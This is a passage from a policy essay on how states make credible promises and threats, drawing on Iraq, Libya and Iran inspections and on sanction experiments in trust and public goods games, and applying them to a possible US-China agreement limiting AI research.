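*Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) tested part of the argument on 1,028 Americans in March 2018. Participants advised their government in an imaginary crisis set in 2025, in which China demands that the United States recognise its claim to the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers and China calls the Diaoyu. If Washington refuses, China will put pressure on US forces in the area. Some participants read that China was the stronger military power in the region, and others that the United States was. Some were also told that China had kept a territorial bargain with Vietnam for five years, and others that it had made further demands on Vietnam after the bargain.

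Participants rated the credibility of the threat and the promise on five-point scales. When China was stronger, they found its threat about 0.4 points more credible and its promise of peaceful relations about 0.2 points less credible. China's record of keeping its bargain with Vietnam made the promise about a third of a point more credible and had no clear effect on the threat's credibility. It also made participants about 13% less willing to resist China's demand.

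Greater power still helped China on balance, because it strengthened the threat more than it weakened the promise. Cebul and colleagues think more power could hurt a country whose threat is already highly credible, since it would mainly add to the fear of exploitation. A country with a large lead in AI might be in that position, though the experiment did not test it. The participants were ordinary citizens with nothing at risk, though those who more closely resembled policymakers gave similar answers. Most Americans would also care much less about these islands than about a rival's superintelligence.

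One kept bargain had a measurable effect, which is encouraging. Governments could try to build a record of keeping bargains through modest AI arrangements, for example by not exploiting what a rival reports through the incident channel.

### Iraq, 1991 to 2003

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. It kept severe economic sanctions in place and promised to lift them once inspectors verified that Iraq had disarmed. A breach could also restart the war.

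Before the war, the IAEA had missed a large secret Iraqi programme to enrich uranium. Afterwards, its inspectors and a new UN commission, UNSCOM, uncovered most of Iraq's weapons work and oversaw the destruction of key sites. Mahdi Obeidi, who ran Iraq's centrifuge research, concluded by 1993 that the inspectors had stripped the country of its machinery for building nuclear weapons.

Iraq made the inspectors' work much harder. In 1991 it secretly destroyed most of its undeclared weapons, along with records that could have proved their destruction. After that, its officials tended to admit only what they thought the inspectors already knew, a pattern American officials called "cheat and retreat". Pauly uses captured recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings to argue that fear explains much of this behavior. As early as August 1991, Saddam complained to advisers that he had handed over everything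 and had not received even a piece of bread in return.

In August 1995 Hussein Kamil, who had overseen Iraq's weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraqi officials assumed he would tell the inspectors everything, so they packed boxes of documents into a henhouse on his farm and hinted that the inspectors should look there. The CIA later judged this a genuine attempt to be honest about the programmes. But the documents showed that Iraq had done more work on biological weapons than the UN had suspected, and Western governments concluded that Iraq was very good at hiding things. The disclosure therefore made Iraq's position worse, much as the theory predicts.

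Washington also gave Iraq less and less reason to expect relief. In March 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons. Saddam told his advisers that Iraq could "have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". Iraq stopped cooperating in August 1998. Two months later, Congress made Saddam's removal official American policy. The inspectors left in December, just before four days of American and British air strikes.

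Iraq had also accused the inspectors of spying. In early 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's operations to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications. Such eavesdropping was especially sensitive because the security services that hid weapons documents also protected Saddam, so information about their movements could help inspectors find the documents or help an enemy find him. Coe and Vaynman's explanation, that Iraq obstructed inspections to protect the regime from overthrow, is therefore a serious rival to Pauly's. The two explanations also reinforce each other, because a government that doubts it will be safe after complying has more to fear from what inspectors learn.

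For almost four years after the strikes, no UN weapons inspectors worked in Iraq, and Western governments had to guess what it was doing. Saddam let inspectors return in November 2002, when an American invasion looked likely. Pauly concedes that the assurance dilemma doesn't explain this decision, because nobody had given Saddam new reason to expect mercy. The inspectors found missiles that exceeded the permitted range by 30 kilometres but no stockpiles of banned weapons. The United States invaded anyway in March 2003, and its search teams found no stockpiles either.

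After 1998, the size of the American demand may explain Iraq's defiance better than doubts about American promises. A ruler has little reason to cooperate with a government that wants him gone, however trustworthy it is. Pauly accepts this and thinks the theory fits best between 1993 and 1998. Saddam also had other motives, and told American interrogators after his capture that he had not wanted Iran to see how weak Iraq was.

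### Libya, 2003 to 2011

The United States and Britain had more success with Libya. They threatened Muammar Qaddafi's government with continued sanctions and possibly force, and promised not to seek its overthrow if it disarmed. Inspectors had previously seen only a small part of Libya's nuclear programme. The country had accepted IAEA monitoring in 1980 but declared only 1,000 of the 2,263 tonnes of uranium ore concentrate it imported around that time. It later bought centrifuges and a warhead design on the black market.

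Pauly attributes the breakthrough to better assurance. From 1998, UN sanctions were tied to Libya's role in the bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, while American sanctions were tied to its weapons. Libya could therefore settle one dispute and get some relief from sanctions before it dealt with the other. The 2003 weapons talks were secret, which kept out hawkish American officials and Israel. American and British spies also showed the Libyans how much they had already discovered. Libya renounced its weapons programmes that December.

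A more popular explanation is that the invasion of Iraq frightened Qaddafi into giving in. American leaders encouraged this view during the 2004 election campaign, when Vice President Dick Cheney liked to point out that Libya's announcement came five days after Saddam's capture. According to Pauly, Qaddafi had been ready to give up the programme before Saddam was captured. Seeing Saddam on television made him hesitate, and he went ahead only after another telephone call with the American and British side. But the invasion surely made the threat more believable, so the case can't show that assurance would have worked without the invasion.

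Other sceptics say Libya traded a failing programme for economic benefits. Its scientists did struggle, but the government was still buying weapon designs and enrichment equipment in 2002, which suggests it thought the programme had a future. Few Libyan records are available, so historians know less about Qaddafi's reasoning than about Saddam's.

After the deal, inspectors could visit the secret sites, and American aircraft carried away centrifuge parts and documents. In 2011, Qaddafi's forces attacked an uprising. NATO countries bombed his forces under a UN mandate to protect civilians, and rebels overthrew and killed Qaddafi. North Korea's government said publicly that disarmament had left Libya open to invasion.

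The United States and Britain could answer that they had made a bargain about weapons, had kept it for more than seven years and had never promised to let Qaddafi attack his own population. They could add that Qaddafi had not fully kept it himself, since Libya's new government declared chemical weapons that he had hidden, and international inspectors confirmed the find after his fall. But these answers may not much reassure a leader who is deciding whether to disarm, because that leader wants to survive later disputes as well as the present one.

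### Iran since 2015

In 2015 Iran accepted limits on uranium enrichment and much closer inspection in a deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. If it refused, Iran faced the threat of lasting sanctions and, less prominently, an American or Israeli attack. If it complied, the six powers promised relief from sanctions they had imposed over its nuclear programme.

*Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (Pauly 2024) presents the nuclear negotiations with Iran as an example of effective assurance. The Obama administration separated the nuclear dispute from its complaints about Iran's missiles and foreign policy, and worked out legislation that limited Congress's ability to interfere with sanctions relief. Iran also began negotiating only after the period when an Israeli attack seemed most likely, which is odd if it was responding to threats. Other possible explanations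 for the agreement are that Barack Obama and Hassan Rouhani, Iran's president from 2013, were more willing to compromise than their predecessors, or that the economic benefits were large enough to persuade Iran.

An earlier episode fits the theory less well. In 2003, after the invasion of Iraq, Iran scaled back its work on nuclear weapons although nobody had tried to assure it that compliance would be respected. The concession was only partial, because Iran moved some of the work underground and into forms it could more easily deny. A severe threat may win some concessions without a convincing promise, but it may also make the remaining work harder to detect.

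Under the 2015 deal, inspectors could monitor Iran's enrichment plants continuously and follow its production of centrifuges. They repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits. In May 2018 Donald Trump took the United States out of the deal and brought back American sanctions. Iran stayed within the limits for about another year, then began to exceed them, and in 2021 it ended the extra access it had granted. By 2025 inspectors still visited the declared enrichment plants but no longer knew how many centrifuges Iran was making.

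Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, two days before American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June, and Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July. The agency had estimated that Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a short step from weapons grade, and it could no longer verify its location. In September Iran and the agency agreed on how to resume inspections, but UN sanctions returned later that month and Iran abandoned the arrangement in November. By the end of 2025, inspectors had visited some undamaged sites but none of the three the United States had bombed.

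Critics of the 2015 deal would say that Iran had always wanted the option of building a weapon and used the American withdrawal as an excuse. Iran may also have limited inspections after the strikes to gain bargaining power, or to hide its uranium from further attack. All of these could be true, but it is harder to dispute that Iran had complied for three years when the United States reimposed sanctions, which would make any later American promise less believable.

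The withdrawal also shows a drawback of separating disputes. Leaving out missiles and Iran's support for armed groups made the deal possible, but gave its American opponents a strong reason to abandon it. A narrow agreement on AI research could have the same weakness if its critics care more about chips, cyberattacks or Taiwan.

### Promises in an AI agreement

An agreement between the United States and China would raise most of the problems that Pauly describes. The United States already restricts China's access to advanced chips for reasons unrelated to any limit on research. Threatening to cut off chips therefore gives Beijing little reason to comply unless Washington also says which restrictions it would lift if China complied. The first declarations could also be awkward, because a government that lists its data centres might reveal a past secret training run. Negotiators could encourage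 honesty by agreeing not to penalise governments for earlier work they disclose.

The country that leads in AI would also have to promise not to abuse its lead. If a rival expects the leader to overpower it eventually, it has little reason to slow its own research and may prefer to attack while it still can. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could credibly commit not to "trample" other countries, even if it gained a decisive strategic advantage. The paper uses "trampling" to mean using AI to threaten another country's survival.

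Talk is cheap, so much of their analysis concerns costly signals, meaning actions that a state would find expensive if it did not mean what it said. They take four kinds from research on international relations:

| Signal | When the state bears the cost | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks the promise | A public pledge to respect other countries' sovereignty |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Money spent on making AI systems follow published rules |
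| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Continued funding for that work |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping the promise | Assets held by a third party |

Suppose an aggressive government would gain 500 by trampling its rivals. If it has tied its hands with a pledge that would cost 50 to break, it still gains 450 by breaking it. The pledge restrains the government only if breaking it would cost at least 500. A reducible cost works the same way, since a state that misbehaves loses its deposit. Sunk and installment costs don't restrain the government at all. If it has already spent 50, it ends up with 450 by trampling and −50 by holding back, so the difference is still 500.

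In the basic version of Patell and Guest's model, costly signals can't reveal which governments are sincere, as they usually do. An aggressive government has even more reason than a peaceful one to avoid an attack while it is still vulnerable, so it will copy any signal that a peaceful government would send. The rival never learns which kind of government it faces and can only check whether the penalty for breaking the promise is large enough to restrain the worst kind.

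### The power-shift and type-shift problems

A penalty that looks large today may be trivial to a country with a decisive strategic advantage. Patell and Guest call this the power-shift problem. Voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country gains from it, and other states may have no way to retaliate. If AI makes the economy grow very quickly, a deposit that would be painful to lose now could become trivial. Patell and Guest suggest depositing things that AI could not make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts.

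The type-shift problem is that a government's intentions can change. A president who means to keep a promise may leave office, or become more ambitious as dominance comes within reach. Suppose that attacking now would cost a rival c, being trampled later would cost it B, and there is a probability p that a peaceful government turns aggressive in the meantime. The rival holds back only if

p × B ≤ c

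If the rival's loss would be 100 from war and 1,000 from being trampled, it will attack once it thinks the chance of being trampled is above 10%. A government that watched the United States drop the Iran deal after one election might think the chance is higher than that.

These calculations assume the worst case, in which the rival is sure that the United States will gain a decisive strategic advantage. In reality, the rival may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will be the one to gain it, or that the United States would use it aggressively. Each doubt makes waiting seem less dangerous. Suppose the rival sees a 30% chance that a decisive advantage is possible and, if it is, a 50% chance that the United States gains one. With the same costs as before, the rival will now wait as long as it thinks the chance that the United States would use the advantage aggressively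 is no more than about 67%. The United States therefore needs to provide much less assurance. Assurance is easier still if the rival expects to catch up later, because the promise then has to last only until it does.

This is the most hopeful part of Patell and Guest's argument, but Beijing's doubts about a decisive advantage may not last. If AI progress convinced Beijing that such an advantage was possible and close, promises that had reassured it would no longer be enough, perhaps suddenly. American officials who boast of an unbeatable lead would also make their own assurances harder to believe. It would make sense to set up the stronger commitments early, while weaker ones still keep the peace.

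### Making a broken promise impossible

A more ambitious approach is to remove the option of trampling, through measures that Patell and Guest call foreclosure guarantees. The United States could build AI systems that lack the most threatening abilities, or that refuse to help with an attack on another country even when their operators demand it. A rival that was certain of this would have no reason to fear those systems.

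But developers can't yet make AI systems refuse reliably. The rival would also have to confirm that nobody had altered the systems after inspection and that no others existed in secret. An AI system without military abilities could still contribute to scientific research that led to new weapons, or help build a successor without the same limits. Engineers might try to design each system to pass its restrictions on to the next, but Patell and Guest warn that this could make mistakes permanent, because people may need to change an AI system's goals to keep it safe.

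For the near future, they suggest combining weaker measures. The United States could write respect for sovereignty into the published rules that its AI systems are meant to follow, appoint officials with a record of restraint, and give Congress more control over military action. But new limits on military action might not cover AI attacks. One bill to reform war powers defined a significant conflict as a combat operation that involves members of the armed forces and lasts more than a week, and a rapid attack by AI systems might not meet either condition. The Trump administration also held that it did not need Congress's approval for the 2025 strikes on Iran. Some steps meant to reassure rivals could alarm them. If the Pentagon announced special oversight for AI-derived weapons, rivals might conclude that it was about to acquire them.

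Three of the proposals are much more speculative. In an escrow arrangement, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips. No one would have to decide when to return the deposit, and the chips would probably hold their value better than money in a world where AI matters more. The United States might try to recapture the chips, but it would have to do so at the same moment it attacked its rival.

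"Active shields" would be weapons that can fire only in response to an attack, or only outside a rival's territory. The location limit would be easier to enforce, because a weapon can detect its location more easily than it can determine who started a war. Active shields would have to make up most of the arsenal, because a rival would otherwise worry about the weapons without these limits.

Automatic degradation would lock or destroy some US assets, such as military data centres, if there were evidence that the United States had struck first. Patell and Guest see a partial precedent in the Iran deal's "snapback" clause. Any participant could report a serious breach to the Security Council, and UN sanctions would then return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. The clause provided an automatic penalty for Iran, but the United States faced nothing similar when it withdrew from the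 deal, so an automatic system for AI would have to bind both sides. A false alarm could also disarm a country that had done nothing wrong.

Patell and Guest accept that the United States is very unlikely to agree to anything like this today. They think it might reconsider if the risk of a preventive war became much greater.

### Restraint with resilience

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China formally commit not to attack each other's AI projects, which is the reverse of MAIM. The essay concedes that they trust each other too little for this to be enough. To make a broken promise less dangerous, each country would also watch the other's progress closely, avoid falling far behind, and protect its infrastructure and society well enough to survive an attack and retaliate.

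The proposal assumes that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, because new scientific ideas will still need testing and factories will still need time to make new products. If so, no government should face a moment when it has to attack or submit. The essay observes that in early 2026 neither Washington nor Beijing seemed to expect such a moment, but it accepts that a single dramatic threshold could change their minds.

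This approach is less vulnerable to the type-shift problem than promises are, because a country's own defences still protect it after its rival elects a new president. But sudden progress could make those defences obsolete before anyone had time to improve them.

Resilience also makes a research agreement harder to enforce and verify. A country that has promised never to attack its rival's AI projects has given up the harshest threat it could make against cheating, so it would have to rely on trade penalties or the loss of other benefits. The essay also recommends hiding and dispersing parts of AI infrastructure, which would make it harder for inspectors to know that they had seen everything. Governments that wanted both resilience and inspections would have to strengthen their data centres while keeping the locations known, which would protect the centres better against hackers than against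 missiles.

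## How sanctions affect trust in experiments

We can't test whether Iraq would have told inspectors more in the 1990s if it had never faced sanctions, but researchers can make that kind of comparison in a laboratory. They give some people a way to punish, withhold it from others, and count how much money each group shares. These experiments are better at showing how a penalty can damage or support goodwill than at predicting how governments would respond to one.

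### The trust game and the public goods game

In a trust game, one player, the investor, can send money to another, the trustee, who decides how much to return. In a common version, each starts with 10 units, and the experimenter triples whatever the investor sends. If the investor sends all 10, the trustee receives 30 and has 40. Returning 20 would then leave both players with 20, and returning nothing would leave the investor with 0. When strangers play only once, a trustee who cares only about money returns nothing, so the amount returned is a rough measure of goodwill.

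In a public goods game, all players face the temptation to free-ride at the same time. Suppose four people have 20 points each and can put any number into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally. If all four contribute everything, each ends with 40. If one contributes nothing and the others contribute everything, each player gets 30 from the pot, so the free-rider ends with 50 and the others with 30. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. Players get back only half of each point they contribute, so a selfish player contributes nothing, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

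Many experiments then let players pay to reduce each other's earnings. Suppose each of the three contributors spends 4 points to reduce the free-rider's earnings by 12. The free-rider drops from 50 to 14 and each contributor from 30 to 26, so the group loses 48 points. If the free-rider contributes everything from then on, the group earns 20 more points a round than before and recovers the loss in three rounds. In a shorter game, punishment would make this group more cooperative but poorer.

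### Threatened fines and minimum demands

Fehr and Rockenbach (2003), in *Detrimental effects of sanctions on human altruism*, tested whether a threat reduces goodwill in the trust game. The players were 238 students at the University of Bonn, and each pair played once, anonymously. Investors said how much they wanted back. In 24 pairs, the investor could not punish a trustee who returned less. In another 45 pairs, the investor could announce a fine of 4 units for returning less, and 30 investors did.

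| Average result | Investor held the fine back | No fine available | Investor threatened the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent by the investor | 8.7 | 6.5 | 6.8 |
| Returned by the trustee | 12.5 | 7.8 | 6.0 |
| Share of the tripled money returned | 47.6% | 40.6% | 30.3% |
| Investor's final earnings | 13.8 | 11.3 | 9.2 |

Part of the gap exists because investors who chose not to threaten a fine also sent more, and trustees tend to reward generosity. Even after controlling for the amounts sent and requested, Fehr and Rockenbach found that a threat reduced the return by about 4.6 units.

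Threatening a fine reduced returns mainly when investors asked for more than an equal split. Trustees returned 22% of the money to these investors if they threatened the fine and 60% if they didn't. For more modest requests, trustees returned 35% with the threat and 43% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Only 15 investors chose not to threaten the fine, so these comparisons rest on very few people.

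The fine was also too small to enforce what investors wanted. They typically asked for more than 10 units, and a selfish trustee would rather pay the fine of 4 than return 10. A larger fine might have got investors more money back regardless of its effect on goodwill, so the experiment is mainly a warning about weak penalties.

Fehr and Rockenbach later showed 50 new investors how trustees had behaved in the first round of the experiment, and 34 still threatened the fine. Fehr and Rockenbach conclude that people want to punish cheats even when it costs them money. Governments may feel the same, or answer to voters who do, and insist on a penalty clause that makes an agreement work less well.

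Falk and Kosfeld's *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006) replaced the fine with a limit on the other player's choices. One player received 120 points and decided how many to pass to a partner, who got double that amount. The partner could leave the choice open or require a minimum. About 140 students in Zurich played the main version, in which the minimum was 10 points. Players passed 23 points on average with a free choice and 17.5 with the minimum. A minimum of 5 cut the average by about half, from 25 to 12. With a minimum of 20, the extra points from selfish players roughly offset the points lost because other players felt less goodwill.

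Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012) repeated the two weaker versions with 476 people and mostly found smaller losses, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The pattern is still a reason to be cautious about token requirements. If an AI incident channel required each government to file at least two reports a year, some officials who would otherwise have filed more might stop at two.

### Fines for late parents

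The best-known result comes from *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), a field study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa, where late parents forced a teacher to stay after closing time. After four weeks of observation, six randomly chosen centres began charging 10 shekels, about $2.70, for each child whose parents arrived at least ten minutes late. These centres dropped the fine twelve weeks later.

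| Average late pickups per centre each week | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

The popular explanation is that the fine turned an obligation to the teacher into a service that parents could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini also offer a non-moral explanation. The parents' contract did not mention lateness, so they could only guess what would happen if they were late too often, and a centre might even have excluded their child. Once the centre announced a small fine, parents had reason to think that nothing worse would happen, and they kept this belief after the fine ended.

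The two explanations have different implications for AI agreements. If penalties displace a sense of duty, even a well-designed penalty may do some harm. If a small penalty backfires because it shows people how little they have to fear, a heavier one could solve the problem. In that case, a government that vaguely fears losing its chip imports might report accidents more promptly than one that knows it faces only a formal complaint.

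Later studies suggest that the Haifa result depends on the circumstances. In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues described a similar situation to people in an online survey. Fines reduced how often respondents expected to be late, and the moral attitudes that supposedly explain the Haifa result did not change. But people may be late more often in practice than they predict in a survey.

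A fine for late pickups appears to have worked in the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) reports that late pickups at the town's 32 centres fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013, the first year of the fine. The town designed the scheme with a working group that included parents, and justified the fine by the trouble lateness caused staff. The charge rose with the length of the delay and the family's income, and the town could exclude children in extreme cases. Any of these features might explain why the result differed from Haifa's. However, the study had no comparison group, and only about 0.6% of pickups were late to begin with.

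### Trust after a sanction ends

A penalty can also make it harder to judge other people, because if everyone contributes while a fine is in force, nobody knows who would have contributed anyway. Mulder and colleagues (2006), in *Undermining trust and cooperation*, tested this by removing a sanction. In three experiments, participants who had played under a sanction trusted their fellow group members less than those who had never had one. The sanction also undermined cooperation in groups whose members had trusted each other at the start.

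Chen, Pillutla and Yao (2009) found in two laboratory experiments that cooperation fell after groups lost a system of rewards and punishments. A moral appeal worked as well as the sanctions, and its effect was more likely to last. People's trust in each other explained the link between sanctions and later cooperation.

In *Exploring Undermining Cooperation Effect of Punishment in Social Dilemma Contexts*, Mizuno and Shimizu (2023) note that studies consistently find lower trust after a sanction ends, but many find no clear change in cooperation. They also ran an experiment with 200 Japanese students in groups of four. For five rounds, half of the groups faced an automatic 12-point penalty for anyone who contributed less than about half of their 20 points. These groups contributed 14.1 points on average, compared with 8.5 in the groups without a penalty. In five more rounds with no penalty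 for anyone, the groups that had faced the penalty averaged 7.7 points and the others 5.7. The difference was not statistically significant, and they had predicted the opposite.

Mizuno and Shimizu suggest that cooperation in their unpunished groups may have been too low to reveal any harm that sanctions do to trust. This fits Mulder and colleagues' finding that a sanction harmed trust where trust was high. If so, penalties between the United States and China might do little damage because there is little goodwill to lose. The same penalties could do more harm among engineers who already share accounts of near misses.

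People also draw conclusions from the decision to introduce a sanction. *The Signalling Power of Sanctions in Collective Action Problems* (van der Weele, 2007) presents a formal model in which a government knows better than its citizens how many of them are selfish. Citizens infer from a heavy penalty that many are, and those willing to cooperate if others do may stop. The government may do better with a light penalty that shows confidence. In an AI agreement, a state that suddenly demanded harsher penalties could make other members think it had discovered cheating.

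Penalties may also be hard to remove. In *The effect of feedback on support for a sanctioning system* (Mulder, van Dijk and colleagues, 2005), 124 students at Leiden University played a public goods game with or without a fine. Those who had played without the fine were reluctant to introduce it unless they heard that their group had failed. Those who had played with it wanted to keep it whether their group had failed or succeeded, and they were more pessimistic about the group's chances. The parties to an agreement that began with heavy penalties might therefore find it difficult to relax them, even after years without a breach.

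*Maintaining cooperation through vertical communication of trust when removing sanctions* (Posten, Uğurlar and colleagues, 2025) reports public goods experiments with 2,823 people that varied what participants heard when a sanction ended. When the experimenters said they were removing the sanction because they trusted most people to contribute enough, contributions were on average 25% higher than when they gave no reason. Saying that they did not trust people had about the same effect as giving no reason, which suggests that people assume distrust unless told otherwise.

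The message also worked when it came from a participant who had held the power to punish. That participant is closer to the position of a state lifting a sanction, but a rival government would look harder for motives behind the message than a student would.

### When punishment supports cooperation

Fehr and Gächter's *Altruistic punishment in humans* (2002) is the classic experiment showing that sanctions can increase cooperation. It put 240 students in groups of four and changed the groups every round, so nobody could punish a free-rider and then benefit from that person's better behaviour. A player could pay 1 point to take 3 from another. In the last round with punishment, more than three-quarters of players contributed at least 15 of their 20 points, while in the last round without it, about three-quarters contributed 5 or fewer.

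People may also come to prefer a system with punishment. In *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions* (2006), Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach let 84 students choose before each of 30 rounds between a group that allowed punishment and one that did not. Only about a third chose punishment at first. By the end, more than 90% had joined the punishing group and were contributing almost everything, while contributions in the other group had fallen close to zero. Players could see that members of the punishing group were earning more and could change groups at no cost. A country that joins a strict AI agreement, by contrast, might have to give up a lead before it sees any benefit.

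Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange (2011) combined 187 results from experiments on rewards and punishments. On average, punishment raised cooperation by about 0.7 standard deviations, a fairly large effect for psychology. Balliet and Van Lange (2013) compared 83 studies from 18 societies and found that punishment worked better in societies where people trust each other more. This suggests that penalties may not be able to replace trust, although the many other differences between societies could also explain the result.

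One reason for such differences is that some people punish cooperators as well as free-riders. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the same public goods game with 1,120 students in 16 cities. In some cities, players often punished people who had contributed more than they had, perhaps in revenge for earlier punishment. With punishment available, average contributions ranged from 18 of 20 points in Boston to fewer than 6 in Athens. Punishing cooperators was more common where civic norms and the rule of law were weak. The rule of law is also weak between states, so even a correct accusation could bring retaliation.

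### Which features decide whether punishment helps

Most experiments change one or two features of the game and hold the rest constant, so they can't show which features matter most. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) varied 14 features at once, including group size, the number of rounds, whether players could talk, what they could see of each other's earnings, and the cost and severity of punishment. The study tested 180 versions of the game, each with and without punishment, on 7,100 people recruited online.

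Punishment raised average contributions from 73% to 80% of what players had. But once groups had paid for the punishment, their average earnings were lower, falling from 0.71 to 0.63 on a scale where 0 means that nobody contributes and 1 means that everyone contributes everything. In a second wave of 20 new versions, each repeated 8 to 12 times for greater precision, contributions rose by a similar amount and earnings fell from 0.72 to 0.68, a drop that was only marginally significant.

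The effects behind these averages varied widely between versions of the game. In the more precise second wave, the effect on earnings ranged from a 44% loss in one version to a 29% gain in another. In the first wave, the gain was 43% in one set of similar versions.

To find out why, Alsobay and colleagues trained a statistical model on the first wave and used it to predict the second. They then scrambled one feature at a time and measured how much worse the predictions became.

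| Feature | Increase in prediction error when scrambled | How it affected punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Players could communicate | 60% | Helped consistently |
| Money started in the common pot, so players had to withdraw it | 18% | Helped if players could withdraw part of it, hurt if they had to choose all or nothing |
| Number of rounds | 11.5% | More rounds helped only if players could communicate |
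| Players could also reward each other | 4.6% | Helped consistently |
| Severity of punishment relative to its cost | Close to zero | No clear effect |

Alsobay and colleagues think communication may help players agree on what they expect of each other and coordinate their punishments, so that they don't all punish one free-rider and miss another. Showing players each other's earnings reduced the benefit of longer games, perhaps because players saw that free-riders were doing well or could tell whom to retaliate against. The experiment could not test these explanations.

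The model explained about half of the variation in the second wave. Alsobay and colleagues also asked 53 academics and 500 members of the public to predict the results, and none of them was more accurate than the model. As a group, the academics did no better than the public, and neither group did much better than guessing the average every time. Far less is known about what penalties would do to an AI agreement, so confident claims about their effects deserve some suspicion.

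The result for communication is a good argument for continuing the US-China dialogue alongside any penalties, even after an accusation. The result for severity is harder to apply. It seems to contradict the theory that a penalty must exceed the gain from cheating, but the punishments were all fairly mild and depended on whether other players chose to pay for them. The experiment therefore doesn't show how people would respond to a penalty that was certain and large enough to make cheating unprofitable. Alsobay and colleagues also warn that their model may have missed a real effect.

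### Agreed rules and one-sided threats

The experiments that found harm differ from those that found benefits in who set the rule and who could punish:

| Study | Who set the rule | Who could punish | Effect on cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fehr and Rockenbach | The investor | The investor | Lower |
| Falk and Kosfeld | The partner | Nobody, but the partner could set a minimum | Lower with weak minimums |
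| Gneezy and Rustichini | The centres | The centres | Lower |
| Deschamps and Pénin | The town, with parents | The town | Higher |
| Fehr and Gächter | The experimenters | Every player | Higher |
| Gürerk and colleagues | The experimenters, but players chose whether to join | Everyone who joined | Higher |

Penalties seem to work better when everyone can use them or when the people who face them have helped to choose them. But these studies also used different games, stakes and sizes of penalty, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of either condition. Fehr and Rockenbach prefer a third explanation, that people accept punishment when it benefits the group but resent it when it benefits the punisher. This would explain why a greedy demand did so much harm in their experiment.

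Agreement may also help by showing people that others are willing to cooperate. Posten and colleagues cite several experiments in which group members learned this by voting on their institutions. If two governments freely accept penalties for breaking a limit on AI research, each learns that the other probably intends to keep it. Signing would be weaker evidence of that intention if one of them had signed under threat of sabotage.

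A rule can look self-serving even if both sides agreed to it and it binds them both. If a ceiling on training runs kept the United States ahead, China might see American enforcement of it much as trustees in the experiments saw a fine attached to a greedy demand. A ceiling that let the trailing country catch up might be easier to enforce, but the leading country would be less willing to sign it.

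Holding back a penalty can also be useful. In the Bonn experiment, trustees returned the most to investors who could have threatened a fine but visibly chose not to, even more than to investors who had no fine available. A state could try something similar by announcing that it will not use a penalty it is entitled to impose for a minor first breach. It would still need to punish serious breaches, because a few trustees in any group will take advantage of restraint, and one state that did so could be enough to ruin an AI agreement.

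Most of these experiments used people with no history of conflict. The closest evidence on rival groups is more favourable to sanctions. Bartoš and Levely (2018), in *Sanctioning and trustworthiness across ethnic groups*, ran a trust game in Afghanistan. Without sanctions, people were more trustworthy towards members of their own ethnic group. Sanctions made them more trustworthy towards other groups but not towards their own, which closed the gap. *Why Trust Out-Groups?* reports another trust game, played between artificial groups. The option to punish made some investors more trusting, but only towards members of the other group. It had no effect on investors whose own group had formed through sharing and exchange.

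A plausible reason is that people expect threats from strangers but are insulted by threats from friends. That would be good news for an agreement between the United States and China, and it fits the idea that sanctions do the most damage where goodwill already exists. But there are only two experiments, and ordinary Afghans playing for money differ greatly from two governments with nuclear weapons.

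Penalties can also fail because people find a way around them. In *When sanctions fail to increase cooperation in social dilemmas* (Mulder, van Dijk and colleagues, 2006), participants had another selfish option that carried no fine. When they did not expect others to cooperate, the sanction left the group worse off. A penalty for large training runs might similarly push a distrustful country towards methods that need fewer chips.

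### From students to states

Students in these games usually know exactly what the others contributed, whereas governments have to rely on inspections that can raise false alarms. Students who lose a round also start the next one with the same endowment and rights as everyone else, so no cheater can become too powerful to punish.

The stakes were also far smaller in the experiments than they would be between governments. Investors in Bonn earned about €4 on average and trustees about €7 for half an hour, so an offended trustee gave up little money by expressing annoyance. A government deciding whether to risk its chip supply or its security would probably think harder about the material consequences, which should make a large penalty more effective than the trust games suggest. On the other hand, governments have to consider national pride and domestic opponents, and can hold a grudge for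 decades.

Governments are also made up of many people. A president may sign an agreement, but lawyers, intelligence officers and company engineers carry it out, and a penalty affects each of them differently. The experiments apply best to the engineers. An engineer deciding whether to tell a foreign colleague about a near miss has little to gain personally and can easily stay silent. For a leader deciding whether to start a secret project, the gains from cheating and the chance of detection probably matter much more than hurt feelings.

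## Graduated enforcement between regulators and AI companies

Regulators have to combine penalties and goodwill when dealing with companies, and they have much more practice at this than governments have with AI agreements. Many use graduated enforcement, in which they start with persuasion and move to heavier penalties only if violations continue.

### The enforcement pyramid

The standard model comes from *Responsive regulation* (1992), by the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite. The book arranges a regulator's options as a pyramid, with the gentle options, which the regulator should use most often, at the wide base.

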